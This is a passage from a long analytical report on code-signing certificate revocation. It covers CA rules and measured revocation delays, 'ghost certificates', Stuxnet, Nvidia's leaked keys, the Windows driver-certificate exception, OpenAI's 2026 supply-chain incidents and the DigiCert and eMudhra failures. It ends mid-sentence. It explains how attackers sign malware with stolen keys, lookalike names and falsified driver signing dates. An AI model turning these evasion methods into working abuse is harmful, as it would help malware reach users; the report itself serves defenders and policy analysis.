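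The general internet standard for revocation lists describes backdating as bad practice, but the Forum permits it because some verifiers treat the revocation date as the date the certificate became invalid.

The rules give the CA 24 hours to revoke a certificate if the private key is compromised, the certificate was used to sign malware, the publisher asks in writing, the publisher never authorised the original request, or someone demonstrates a way to work out the private key. For other problems, such as false information in the certificate or a breach of the publisher's agreement, the CA has up to five days, though it should still try to act within 24 hours. A revoked certificate must stay on the revocation list for at least ten years after it expires. This is better than the deletions researchers found in 2017, but timestamped malware can remain valid for longer than ten years.

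These deadlines are fairly new. CAs had seven days when Kim and colleagues made their measurements. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-18* (2023) set stricter requirements for stolen keys and malicious code, which CAs had to meet by 15 April 2024. Martijn Katerbarg of the CA Sectigo proposed the change, and five CAs and Microsoft voted for it.

The 24 hours start only when the CA has the evidence it needs to act. The CA must first investigate, considering the kind of problem, the number of reports and who made them. A report from an antivirus organisation counts for more than an anonymous complaint. The rules set no clear deadline for the investigation, so a CA could take weeks to reach a decision, revoke the certificate the next day and argue that it had met the 24-hour limit.

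### How long does revocation take?

A revocation list shows the revocation date the CA chose, but not the day the CA added the entry. To find out when certificates appeared on the lists, Kim and colleagues used their daily downloads from 2017, which contained 2,617 new entries. In data from Symantec and VirusTotal, they found malware signed with 254 of these certificates. They counted the days from when the malware was first detected to when the certificate appeared on the list.

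CAs took an average of 171.4 days to revoke the certificates. The median was only 38 days, but a minority of revocations took far longer, the slowest taking 1,553 days, or more than four years.

These figures do not prove that CAs broke the seven-day rule, because the count began when antivirus products detected the malware, and the CA may not have heard about it until much later. Whatever the reason for the delay, the signature remained valid for users in the meantime. The average also leaves out certificates that CAs never revoked, so it understates how long abuse lasts overall.

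In a 2017 paper, Kim and colleagues reported a similar number for a different measure, the estimated probability that a certificate is still unrevoked a given time after its first use on malware. This probability fell slowly for 5.6 years and then levelled off at 80%, so they expected CAs never to revoke four in five of these certificates.

Signed malware also goes undetected for a time, which adds to the delay in revocation. Zhao and colleagues found that malware signed with a stolen key was first detected by VirusTotal an average of 66 days after signing. The average was 25 days for certificates obtained with a stolen identity and 39 days for those obtained with an invented one. Malware signed with a stolen key may be harder to spot because it carries the name of a publisher with a record of harmless software.

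The 66-day period ends at detection, so it does not measure how quickly CAs revoke certificates. The average covers only cases in which a CA cited key compromise as its reason for revoking, or which the researchers could link to such a case. It excludes unnoticed key thefts, and malware signed with those keys may well go undetected for longer.

### How often do certificate authorities revoke?

Zhao and colleagues downloaded 6.9 million files from VirusShare, a public library of malware, and kept the signed Windows programs. A security company also supplied 3.8 million signed files that it had gathered between 2006 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and kept only the files that at least three antivirus products on VirusTotal classed as malicious, which left 3,216,113 files.

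More than half of these were potentially unwanted programs, such as adware, which annoy users but do less harm than malware. The researchers used antivirus products' labels to separate them from the malware. They also excluded files with copied signatures or untrusted certificates, since Windows already warns about those. This left 228,206 malware files, signed with 11,797 certificates from recognised CAs. The CAs had revoked 2,072 of these certificates.

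Two earlier studies measured the same thing in smaller collections.

| Study | Main source of files | Antivirus products that had to flag a file | Malware certificates revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotzias and colleagues (2015) | VirusShare | More than 3 | 17% |
| Kim and colleagues (2017) | Computers of Symantec customers | At least 20 | 27 of 111 (24.3%) |
| Zhao and colleagues (2026) | A security company and VirusShare | At least 3 | 2,072 of 11,797 (17.6%) |

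Zhao and colleagues note that their revocation rate is lower than the one from 2017, but this isn't good evidence that CAs have become worse at revoking, because the two studies chose their malware differently. The 2017 researchers wanted only obvious malware that they could examine by hand, so they required 20 antivirus products to agree. Malware that so many products recognise is also more likely to have come to a CA's attention. The two studies also collected malware from different sources, and neither collection is a random sample of the malware in circulation.

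The 2017 sample is also very small. Even if it had been random, the margin of error for a proportion p in a sample of n certificates would be about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.243 × 0.757/111) ≈ 0.08,

or eight percentage points in either direction. The true rate could have been anywhere from 16% to 32%, a range that includes the new figure. The same caution applies to wrong revocation dates, which the 2017 study found in seven of 27 cases. The three studies do agree that CAs leave most of these certificates unrevoked.

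Kim and colleagues also found in 2017 that the revocation rate depended on the kind of abuse. CAs had revoked 15.3% of the certificates with stolen keys, 40.9% of those issued to impostors and four of the five issued to shell companies. CAs may hesitate to revoke a certificate when a real company's software depends on it. They may also find it easier to recognise a certificate as fraudulent when it is used only for malware.

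The 2026 study omits malware that escaped the antivirus products on VirusTotal. Its threshold of three products may include some harmless files, although raising it to four or lowering it to two changed the total by less than half a percent. The findings about particular kinds of abuse are based on only 602 certificates, because CAs seldom publish a specific reason for a revocation. The researchers could not classify the other 22,650 certificates from recognised CAs.

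SignTool, Microsoft's program for making and checking signatures, accepted 91,346 of the 228,206 malware files (40%) even with revocation checks included. Unrevoked certificates were found on 178,376 files, but many of these presumably failed because the certificate had expired and the file had no timestamp. Antivirus software may still block malware whose signature is accepted.

### New certificates under almost the same name

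Revoking a certificate achieves little if the attacker can buy another. The CA/Browser Forum forbids CAs from issuing new certificates to anyone they have found to have intentionally signed malicious code. Each CA must keep a record of the certificates it has revoked for signing such code and check new applicants against it. A publisher that was the victim of a theft may receive a replacement, but normally not after a second theft.

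Attackers can get past this check by changing their names slightly. Zhao and colleagues searched for similar names among the 23,252 certificates from recognised CAs that had signed malware or unwanted programs. They used text-matching methods, then used GPT-4, a language model, to judge the results, and found that 5,999 certificates (25.8%) had a name that closely resembled another in the set.

Some of the differences between names could be innocent, since companies do not always write their own names consistently. The most common differences were in capital letters and abbreviations, such as "LLC" in place of its Russian equivalent "OOO". Others are hard to explain except as deceit. One applicant replaced the capital "I" in "SOLUTIONS" with a small "l", which looks almost identical. Another 20 certificates contained a special character that looks like an ordinary space but makes a computer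 treat the names as different.

The researchers grouped certificates that appeared to belong to the same holder, using names and public keys. In 315 groups, CAs had revoked some of the certificates used for malware and left others active. One group consisted of 18 certificates from Sectigo. On 25 June 2021, antivirus products first detected malware signed with one of them, and Sectigo then hard-revoked the two oldest. The attacker then obtained 16 more from Sectigo, which eventually revoked seven of them.

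Sectigo had already linked this customer to malware, so comparing names more carefully might have prevented many of the later certificates. CAs could also refuse names that contain invisible or misleading characters, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. Name checks would not stop an attacker who uses unrelated companies. Kotzias and colleagues reported that OutBrowse, a distributor of unwanted programs, used 40 companies in six countries to obtain 97 certificates from five CAs.

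OutBrowse also shows the weakness of having each CA keep its own record. In the 2026 study, more than a third of the groups with several certificates had certificates from more than one CA. The Forum's rules recommend, but do not require, that CAs also check at least one outside database of suspected malware publishers.

### Ghost certificates

Sometimes a CA wants to revoke a certificate and cannot. Zhao and colleagues introduced the term "ghost certificate" for an abused certificate that nobody can revoke any longer.

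1. An intermediate CA has a certificate that runs from 2014 to 2024. In 2016 it issues a two-year certificate to a publisher. A thief steals the publisher's key and timestamps malware in 2017.
2. The publisher's certificate expires in 2018 and the intermediate CA's in 2024. The malware remains valid, because the verifier judges the chain of certificates as of 2017.
3. The CA destroys the intermediate CA's private key. A European standard for CAs, ETSI EN 319 411-1, requires this once the certificate has expired, according to the researchers.
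4. In 2026 somebody finds the malware and reports it. The CA agrees that it should revoke the publisher's certificate, but a revocation list or OCSP answer must carry a signature. By default, Windows expects that signature to come from the intermediate CA that issued the certificate, and its key no longer exists.

The CA has good reason to destroy the old key, because a thief might be able to use it to forge certificates or revocation answers. A CA can use a separate key to sign its OCSP answers, but the CA/Browser Forum's rules require the issuing CA to sign that key's certificate. Once the issuing key is destroyed, the CA cannot certify a replacement for that separate key.

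Zhao and colleagues found the problem when they reported abused certificates to a major CA, which replied that it could not revoke some of them because the intermediate certificate had expired. The CA did not explain further, but the researchers inferred from its published policy, which follows the European standard, that the key had been destroyed.

Of the 9,725 certificates in the study's collection that attackers had used on malware and CAs had not revoked, 3,789 (38.96%) met at least one of the same conditions. The issuer's certificate had expired for 3,545 of these and had itself been revoked for 35, and 411 came from CAs that had shut down, such as StartCom. Some certificates fall into more than one group.

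The total is an estimate, because the researchers worked from data about the revocation lists and did not ask a CA to try revoking each certificate. Some CAs may have kept their old keys. But a second case confirms that a CA can lose the ability to revoke a certificate. A certificate issued in 2016 had signed more than 60 harmless files before somebody began to use it for malware. Shortly before it expired, it signed a program linked to the hacking group APT27. The CA confirmed that it could no longer revoke the certificate. Windows blocks that program, but the researchers found that other malware signed with the same certificate still passes the signature check.

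Zhao and colleagues blame ghost certificates on the design of the system, not on negligence by CAs. This seems only partly right. Ghost certificates explain why some old abuse can no longer be fixed, but not why CAs so seldom revoked in time. A certificate becomes a ghost only if nobody revokes it while its issuer still can, and in the example above the CA had seven years to do so after the malware was signed. The other 5,936 unrevoked certificates did not meet the conditions for ghosts.

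The number of certificates that can't be revoked because their issuer has expired will grow, since every intermediate certificate eventually expires. The researchers suggest that CAs sign revocation responses with separate keys and that Microsoft change Windows to accept those responses. CAs could then revoke certificates long after the issuer had expired. This would not help with StartCom's certificates unless somebody else took over its revocation duties.

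### Is it the certificate authority's job to look for malware?

CAs can object that they verify identities and are poorly placed to police malware. A CA does not normally receive the programs its customers sign, and it has no antivirus software on users' computers. It may also face a dispute over whether a file is malicious. Kim and colleagues contacted publishers whose keys seemed to have been stolen. Eight replied, and two argued that the antivirus products were wrong. The researchers rechecked the files and concluded that they were malware, but a CA that revoked certificates at the first accusation would sometimes disable an innocent company's software.

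Even security companies see only part of the problem. In 2018, Kim and colleagues estimated how many unrevoked certificates attackers were using for malware with a method that biologists use to count wild animals. If one collection contains n₁ of these certificates, another contains n₂, and p certificates appear in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / p.

For example, if two companies know of 200 and 150 certificates and have 50 in common, the estimate is 200 × 150 / 50 = 600, although together they have seen only 300. Weekly estimates for 2017, based on data from Symantec and VirusTotal, ranged from 1,004 to 1,786 certificates. On average, the estimate was 2.74 times the number the two sources had observed together. The true figure was probably higher, because security companies exchange samples, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

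CAs could hardly be expected to find the certificates on their own when Symantec and VirusTotal together missed nearly two thirds of them. The CA/Browser Forum requires CAs to accept reports at any hour, to investigate and to publish instructions for reporting abuse, but not to search for abuse themselves. In 2015, Kotzias and colleagues found an address or form for reporting abuse at only four of the 17 CAs and CA brands they examined.

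The objection applies much less to the work that follows a report. Only the CA that issued a certificate can revoke it. Without analysing malware, the CA can choose an earlier revocation date once it knows when the first malicious file was signed, and it can compare an applicant's name with the names on certificates it has already revoked. It also controls how long it can keep signing revocation lists, within the standards it follows.

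Differences between CAs suggest that their own conduct matters. In 2015 the CA with the best record had revoked 43% of the certificates it issued to publishers of malware and unwanted programs, far above the overall rate. In the 2026 study, Sectigo, COMODO and WoSign accounted for a much larger share of abused certificates than of legitimate software. Price did not explain which CAs attackers preferred. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of customers each CA attracts, but careful checks very likely matter too.

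Zhao and colleagues want CAs to use antivirus products to monitor what their customers sign. This would be difficult unless CAs had a way to obtain the files. They also propose that a CA review all of a customer's certificates when it finds one being abused, which is more practical because the CA already has the records. Some CAs told the researchers they had tried to flag suspicious identities, with limited success.

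CAs do act on good evidence. When the researchers sent lists of abused certificates to Sectigo, GlobalSign and Entrust, all three confirmed the abuse and revoked the certificates. Antivirus companies had known about much of this malware for years, so regular reports from them would probably achieve more than asking CAs to search for malware themselves.

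## What happened when software publishers lost control of their signing keys?

A publisher whose signing key leaks needs its CA to revoke the certificate, but its customers may depend on legitimate programs signed with the same certificate. The hardware makers Realtek and JMicron faced this problem in 2010, as did Nvidia in 2022 and OpenAI twice in 2026. Windows kept loading malicious drivers signed with the hardware makers' keys. OpenAI knew of no malware signed with its keys, so it had some choice about when to revoke.

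### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm, or self-copying program, built for sabotage. It spread between Windows computers over local networks and on USB drives, looking for those used to program Siemens industrial controllers. When it found one, it changed the controller's code and hid the change. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran.

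The earliest Stuxnet sample Symantec had seen when it wrote the dossier, from June 2009, had no signed drivers. On 25 January 2010 the attackers signed a driver with the key of Realtek, a Taiwanese chip maker. A later driver was signed with the key of JMicron, another Taiwanese company. ESET's *A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568* (2010) reported that JMicron's genuine drivers carried the same certificate. The attackers had therefore stolen JMicron's own key rather than tricking a CA into issuing a certificate in its name.

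Investigators could only guess how the keys got out. ESET's *Win32/Stuxnet signed binaries* (2010) pointed out that both companies had offices in the same science park in Hsinchu, and Symantec speculated that somebody had physically entered both premises. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* considered both an insider and malware that steals keys from infected computers as possible explanations.

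VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported the worm on 17 June 2010. The CA, VeriSign, revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July, 29 days after that report and almost six months after the attackers signed the driver. The cryptographer Peter Gutmann blamed part of the delay on poor communication, writing in *A mighty fortress is our PKI, Part II* (2010) that VeriSign learned it needed to act only when the story reached the news. The second revocation was faster. ESET found the JMicron driver on 17 July, and VeriSign revoked JMicron's certificate on 22 July.

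Neither revocation stopped the drivers from loading. Kaspersky told users that Stuxnet would still infect their computers and that its driver would still load without a warning. It saw only one benefit, which was that the attackers could not sign any more malware. Even that benefit was small for Realtek's certificate, which had already expired in June. CISA's *USB Malware Targeting Siemens Control Software (Update C)*, a US government advisory, noted that Windows installed the drivers without a warning despite the expiry.

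Kaspersky's explanation, that certificates work this way in general, is incomplete. Kim and colleagues found that the CA had backdated the revocation of one of the two certificates to the day the attackers signed the malware, so a verifier that checked for revocation would have rejected the driver. The more likely cause is the Windows kernel, which ignored revocation when Avast tested it years later.

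Even if the kernel had checked for revocation, it would have been too late to protect the intended victims. Symantec traced the infections to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran, which the attackers had infected between June 2009 and May 2010, the last of them two months before the first revocation. The computers used to program the controllers were also usually offline, so news of a revocation would have been hard to deliver to them. At best, revocation could have limited the worm's spread to other organisations. The JMicron driver hardly spread. Kaspersky detected it only twice after 20 July, once in Russia and once in Ukraine.

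### Nvidia's expired certificates

On 24 February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed to have spent about a week inside the systems of the graphics chip maker Nvidia and copied a terabyte of data. Nvidia confirmed that intruders had taken employee passwords and proprietary information, but did not confirm the amount, according to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022). The files that Lapsus$ published included two code-signing certificates. One was valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018, according to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022).

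Malware signed with Nvidia's leaked certificates appeared within a day, so the private keys must have leaked too. Researchers found a tool for stealing passwords, a utility for tampering with the kernel and a program that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. The first samples found all used the certificate that had expired in 2014, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*.

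A signature made on an ordinary program in 2022 with a certificate that expired in 2014 should fail, because no genuine timestamp can date it to before the certificate expired. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* confirms that Windows typically rejects such files. The signature might still help them get past some security products. Drivers were more dangerous because Microsoft had always let Windows load drivers whose certificates had expired, since otherwise a working computer could fail on the day a certificate ran out.

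In early March, Tom's Hardware still hoped Microsoft would issue an update to block the certificates. ThreatDown thought Microsoft might be reluctant because a block could also disable legitimate Nvidia drivers. David Weston, a Microsoft vice president, advised administrators to use a Windows feature that lets an organisation decide which Nvidia drivers may load. The feature is difficult to configure, so it was little help to home users.

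Revocation by the CA alone would not have stopped the drivers, because the kernel's signature check ignored both revocation and expiry. ThreatDown explained that Windows would also have needed an update listing the certificates as untrusted. In practice, therefore, Microsoft decided whether to block the drivers, although another company had issued the certificates and a third had lost the keys.

The reports differed on which computers were at risk. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* mentioned only older Windows systems, because Windows 10 version 1607 had introduced stricter rules for drivers. ThreatDown and Tom's Hardware pointed out that those rules exempted certificates issued before 29 July 2015. Both of Nvidia's certificates were exempt, and the newer one had been issued two days before the cutoff.

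### The exception for old driver certificates

Since version 1607, Windows 10 has required publishers to submit new kernel drivers to Microsoft for signing. Microsoft made three exceptions so that older drivers would keep working. The rule did not apply to computers upgraded from an earlier version of Windows, or to computers with Secure Boot turned off. (Secure Boot checks the software a computer loads as it starts.) Microsoft also exempted any driver signed with a certificate issued before 29 July 2015 under the cross-signing programme.

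This last exception depended on the age of the certificate, not the age of the driver, so anyone with an old key could sign a new driver and have Windows treat it as an old one. In 2023 Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, reported that attackers had used the exception to deploy thousands of malicious drivers. The attackers falsified the signing dates to fall within the certificates' validity periods. A genuine timestamp authority would have recorded the true date, but Windows accepted these drivers without such a timestamp.

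Talos found a file on GitHub with more than a dozen expired certificates and their private keys. Some came from the 2015 leak of data from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company. Others had appeared on a Chinese-language forum for software pirates, and Talos could not tell how anyone had first obtained them. People used the keys to sign drivers for game cheats, to sign a malicious driver that hijacked web browsers, and to re-sign a commercial driver after removing its copy protection.

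CAs had never revoked many of these certificates. Talos wrote that the method worked only with unrevoked ones, which seems to conflict with Avast's experiment on the kernel. Talos did not report a test with a revoked certificate. It may have been thinking of certificates that Microsoft itself had blocked, which the kernel does reject.

Microsoft responded by blocking every certificate that Talos had named. It also acted against malicious drivers reported by the security companies Talos, Sophos and Trend Micro. Sophos' *Microsoft revokes malicious drivers in Patch Tuesday culling* (2023) dates that step to the update of 11 July 2023. Microsoft added these drivers to Driver.STL, a list that the kernel checks and that users cannot turn off. New versions of the list arrive through Windows Update, so the kernel can reject a driver without contacting a CA's server.

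The drivers on that list had all passed Microsoft's certification programme, so attackers could evidently get malicious drivers signed by the official route as well as through the exception. SecurityWeek noted that Microsoft had attributed similar activity to the abuse of some developer accounts and had said that nobody had broken into its systems.

The block should have stopped drivers signed with the named certificates on every computer that received it, which VeriSign's revocations in 2010 did not do. But the exception remained, and an attacker with a different old key could still use it. Microsoft began to close the exception only with the driver policy of April 2026.

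By then Microsoft knew much more about what it might break. Waxman wrote that the company designed the policy using billions of records of drivers loading on customers' computers over two years. In 2010 Gutmann had asked how many 64-bit computers would stop working if Windows enforced the Realtek and JMicron revocations, and he had no way to find out. Some people will still lose a driver they need. Microsoft gives home users no way to exempt an individual driver, so they must do without it or turn off the whole policy.

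### OpenAI and the Axios attack

Axios is a free JavaScript library that programs use to send requests over the web, and developers download it more than 100 million times a week. In late March 2026, attackers took over a lead maintainer's account and published two malicious versions, which installed a program that gave the attackers remote control of the user's computer. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* (2026) reported that the versions were online for a few hours and that security experts attributed the attack to North Korean hackers.

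OpenAI downloaded a compromised version of Axios, a developer tool, on 31 March. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the malicious code ran in an automated workflow used to sign the company's Mac apps. The workflow had access to a signing certificate and to the material OpenAI used for notarization, Apple's scan and approval of Mac apps. Four products depended on both: the ChatGPT desktop app, the Atlas browser and two versions of Codex, a coding tool.

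OpenAI traced the mistake to the workflow's configuration. The workflow identified one component by a label that the component's maintainers could move to a new version, when it should have specified an exact version. It also set no minimum age for new packages. Since the malicious versions disappeared within hours, a minimum age of one day would probably have kept them out.

The company concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, partly because of the order of steps in the workflow and the times at which the malware ran and the certificate became available. It found no sign that anyone had misused the certificate, and no unauthorised changes in its published apps, but still treated the certificate as compromised. By 10 April, when it announced the incident, it had stopped new notarizations under the old certificate and released apps signed with a new one. It scheduled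 full revocation of the old certificate for 8 May.

### OpenAI and the TanStack attack

On 13 May, five days after that date, OpenAI announced a second incident. Attackers had planted malware in TanStack, another popular set of JavaScript libraries, as part of a wider campaign. The Record's *OpenAI asks macOS users to update after TanStack npm supply chain attack* reported that the campaign also affected packages tied to several other AI companies.

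This time the malware reached two employees' computers and, through them, some of OpenAI's private source code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) confirms that the attackers copied a limited amount of "credential material", which can include passwords, access tokens and keys. The repositories also held signing certificates. OpenAI described its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android as "impacted" but did not say whether the attackers had copied them.

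After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun to introduce protections such as a minimum age for new packages, but the two computers had not yet received them. OpenAI again found no malware signed with its certificates. It stopped notarizations under the old Mac certificate, prepared new versions of its apps and scheduled the old certificate to be revoked on 12 June.

The second exposure was more serious than the first. In April, OpenAI thought it unlikely that anything useful had left the signing workflow, and only Mac apps were involved. In May, it knew that the attackers had taken some credentials from repositories containing signing certificates for several operating systems.

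### Revoke at once or wait?

The dates of the Axios incident show what OpenAI gained and risked by waiting. The table is based on the worst case, in which a thief got the key.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the thief could do on a Mac | Old versions of OpenAI's apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | The signing workflow runs the malware | Sign fake apps and perhaps get them notarized | Work normally |
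| By 10 April | OpenAI stops new notarizations | Sign fake apps, which macOS blocks by default | Work and can update themselves |
| 8 May | Planned revocation | Sign fake apps, which macOS rejects as revoked | macOS blocks new downloads and launches |

If OpenAI had asked for revocation on 31 March, macOS would have begun to block its genuine apps before replacements existed. Even on 10 April, when replacements were ready, immediate revocation would have made them harder to deliver, because a blocked app cannot update itself. Users whose app no longer opened would have had to search for a new installer while OpenAI was warning customers about fake ones in emails, advertisements and file-sharing links. OpenAI gave this as one reason for the delay, which let most users update through the app they already had.

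It is unclear how many apps revocation would have disabled, because OpenAI wrote in one place that macOS would block launches of old versions and in another that it might block only first-time launches. If the second description is right, many existing users would have been unaffected and the case for waiting was weaker.

The choice can be written as a comparison. Let R be the number of people who will update their app during the next day, p the probability that a thief has the key, and m the number of Macs that the thief could infect in a day. Let b be the share of those infections that notarization prevents, and let one infection do as much harm as w disabled apps. Waiting another day is worthwhile if

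R > p × m × (1 − b) × w.

Suppose that a million people have the old app, 5% of those remaining update each day, p is 5%, and m and w are both 1,000. Without notarization, the right-hand side is 0.05 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 50,000, which equals the number of people who update on the first day, so the publisher gains nothing by waiting. If notarization prevents 95% of infections, the right-hand side falls to 2,500 and waiting makes sense for about 58 days. With the same notarization but a p of 50%, waiting makes sense for only about two weeks.

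These figures are invented, but they show why a publisher should wait less when theft is more likely. However, OpenAI gave users 28 days from the announcement in April, when it thought theft unlikely, and 30 days in May, when it knew that attackers had taken credentials. The 30-day delay was reasonable if OpenAI had good evidence that the signing keys were not among those credentials, but it published none.

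Both times, OpenAI promised to move up the revocation if it found misuse, which helps only if somebody notices it quickly. In Zhao and colleagues' study of Windows malware, files signed with stolen keys went undetected for an average of 66 days, more than twice as long as either delay. A fake version of a famous app might be noticed sooner, but a file sent to a few chosen victims might not.

The choice was especially hard because revoking a Mac certificate affects everything the publisher has signed with it. For a Windows certificate, the CA could set the revocation date to 31 March, the day of the exposure, so that releases with earlier timestamps would stay valid.

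A publisher of Windows software may also have less time to decide, because a 24-hour limit applies once the CA has evidence of a key compromise. A CA can meet such a deadline. DigiCert did so after a breach of its own systems in 2026, when it revoked 60 certificates, 27 of them linked to the attacker, according to Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026). But a publisher that suspects a theft and considers it unlikely, as OpenAI did in April, may have no evidence that would start the 24 hours.

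Gutmann argued in 2010 that some certificates are "too widely-used to revoke". If VeriSign had asked him, he would have advised against revoking JMicron's certificate, which had signed drivers for 64-bit Windows. JMicron made disk controllers, and if Windows blocked the driver for a computer's disk, the computer might not start. He thought revocation could do far more damage worldwide than the malware, which antivirus products already detected.

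The damage Gutmann feared did not happen. Windows did not enforce the revocations, so Stuxnet's drivers kept working, and Kaspersky told owners of Realtek and JMicron hardware that theirs would too. If Windows had enforced them, his objection would have been strong, at least until the two companies had distributed replacements. It is weaker when a key is public, as Nvidia's were, because anyone can then sign new malware every day, and antivirus products may take time to recognise each new file.

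### What notarization would not have stopped

Stopping notarization let OpenAI act against a possible thief without disabling its own apps. macOS would block a new fake app by default, while the genuine apps, which Apple had already notarized, kept running. For ordinary Mac users who followed the warnings, this removed most of the risk of waiting until May or June.

Stopping notarizations could not undo anything Apple had already approved. The Axios malware ran on 31 March in a workflow that also had access to OpenAI's notarization material, and OpenAI did not say when it stopped notarizations. For up to ten days, a thief might have been able to submit a fake app, and Apple's scan looks only for known malware. OpenAI later reviewed every notarization under the old certificate and found only those it expected, which is good evidence that nobody submitted one. If somebody had, the fake app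 would have kept its approval until Apple revoked the certificate or issued a revocation ticket for the file.

The malware could also have altered a genuine app inside the workflow before OpenAI signed it. OpenAI would then have submitted the altered app for notarization itself, so blocking submissions from strangers would not have helped. OpenAI's check of its published software protected against this.

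Users can also override the block. Someone who believes that a fake installer comes from OpenAI may follow instructions to ignore the warning, and the company's name on the signature makes the installer more convincing. macOS versions before 10.15 do not require notarization by default, so they might not have shown the warning.

In the TanStack incident, the largest gap was on Windows, which has no equivalent requirement. OpenAI re-signed its Windows apps with a new certificate and told users they did not need to do anything. But a new certificate does not cancel the old one, and OpenAI announced a revocation date only for macOS. If the attackers had copied the Windows key, they could have signed malware in OpenAI's name until the CA revoked the certificate, and soft fail might have let some of it through even then. If OpenAI kept the key in secure hardware, as the industry's rules require,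 the attackers could not have copied it. They might still have used it remotely with stolen login details, but only until OpenAI replaced those details, which it did for all affected repositories.

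## What happens when the certificate authority itself fails?

A thief with one publisher's key can sign files only in that publisher's name, and the CA can respond by revoking one certificate. But an intermediate CA's key lets a thief issue certificates in any name. The thief generates a key pair, writes a certificate that binds the public key to "Microsoft Corporation" or a small software company, and signs it with the intermediate CA's key. The forged certificate chains to a trusted root, so a verifier accepts it and the files signed with it.

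When an intermediate CA's key is stolen, the CA cannot revoke the forged certificates one by one, because it does not know the serial numbers the forger made up. The forger can also leave the revocation addresses out of a certificate, or use the stolen key to sign an empty revocation list. The root CA therefore has to revoke the intermediate CA's own certificate, or the makers of verifiers have to block it. Either step stops the forgeries, but it also invalidates every genuine certificate the intermediate CA has issued.

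Two certificate authorities (CAs) failed in 2026. In April, attackers broke into DigiCert's support systems and obtained genuine certificates without needing the company's keys. In October, a researcher found that anyone could work out the private keys of eight intermediate CAs run by eMudhra, an Indian company. DigiCert could look up the certificates it had to revoke, but eMudhra could not list any certificates that strangers might have forged.

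### The DigiCert breach

On 2 April 2026 an attacker contacted DigiCert's support staff through a customer chat channel and sent a ZIP file that was supposed to contain a screenshot but instead contained a Windows screensaver, a type of file that can run code. DigiCert's security software blocked four attempts to infect a computer, but the fifth succeeded, according to Security.NL's *DigiCert gehackt door middel van malafide screensaver-bestand*. DigiCert investigated the infection and concluded that it had the incident under control.

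The attacker had also infected a second analyst's computer. DigiCert found it eleven days later, after a tip from an outside researcher. Hackread's *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware* reports that one of the two computers lacked the company's monitoring software and that DigiCert had only partly configured it on the other.

From the second computer, the attacker reached an internal portal where support analysts can see a customer's account as the customer sees it. Analysts could not place or manage orders there, but they could see the initialization codes for approved certificates that DigiCert had not yet delivered. DigiCert acknowledged, in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, that anyone with a code and an approved order could collect the certificate. These were extended validation (EV) certificates, for which a CA checks the applicant's identity more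 strictly. DigiCert had presumably checked the real customers properly, but someone else was still able to collect their certificates.

DigiCert had revoked 60 certificates by 17 April and tied 27 of them to the attacker. Outsiders had reported 11 of the 27 after finding them on malware, and DigiCert's investigation found the other 16, according to Help Net Security. The company revoked the remaining 33 as a precaution because it could not confirm that the customers controlled them. It also cancelled pending orders and later changed the portal to hide the codes.

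The Hacker News (2026) gave the same totals months later, when the security company Expel attributed the attack to part of a Chinese cybercrime group known as GoldenEyeDog. The certificates came from four intermediate CAs. The attackers used them to sign malware called Zhong Stealer, which researchers have linked to cryptocurrency theft.

DigiCert met the 24-hour deadline for each certificate once it discovered the problem. But 15 days passed between the attacker's first message and 17 April, and the attacker could sign malware for part of that time. Outsiders reported 41% of the certificates tied to the attacker, and the researcher's tip also led DigiCert to the second computer. DigiCert described itself as lucky, and without that help it might have taken much longer to find the other 16 certificates.

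DigiCert could still use its records to identify which customer accounts the attacker could have viewed, and then revoke every doubtful certificate without waiting for malware to turn up.

### Microsoft Defender removes the wrong certificates

By early May, Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, had begun mistakenly identifying some of DigiCert's root certificates as a Trojan horse, and on some computers it removed them. Windows treats a program signed under a missing root much like one signed with a homemade certificate, so the error threatened legitimate software from many publishers.

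Writing for DigiCert in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, Hanspal (2026) attributed the false alarm to a faulty Defender update and described the April breach as a separate event. Microsoft corrected the detection in a new update, which should also have restored the missing certificates.

The breach involved 60 certificates, but removing a root affects every certificate beneath it. A vendor that can make millions of computers distrust a root within hours can spread a mistake just as quickly. In this case the vendor could also distribute the correction quickly, because Defender kept receiving updates after removing the roots.

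### How eMudhra made keys that anyone could guess

A CA generates its keys in a formal procedure called a key ceremony. eMudhra held one on 30 April 2025 for 16 new intermediate CAs. The company gave its account of what went wrong in a report of 10 November 2026, which *eMudhra security incident* (Mahadik, 2026) and iTnews describe.

eMudhra generated the keys correctly inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and signs with them. It intended to use the keys at new sites in the United States and Europe, but supply problems had delayed the hardware. It also wanted the CA Sectigo to cross-sign the new intermediate CAs before a change in browser makers' rules on 15 June. The company therefore held the ceremony at an existing data centre and planned to move the keys later.

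The source and destination modules came from different manufacturers. eMudhra's staff wrote a Python script to encrypt each key before the transfer and decrypt it afterward. On the day of the ceremony, they rehearsed the transfer with the source module's certified security mode switched off. After decrypting each key, the script read its value from the computer's memory and used it to create a new key in the destination module. Eight of the 16 keys were elliptic-curve keys, and a faulty line in the script kept only the first byte of their values.

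A private key of this type is a whole number d. The public key is a point Q on a curve, computed as

Q = d × G,

where G is a starting point that everyone knows. On the P-384 curve, which eMudhra used, d is a random number up to about 2³⁸⁴, or 4 × 10¹¹⁵. Nobody can feasibly work back from Q to a number of that size. The faulty line in effect replaced d with

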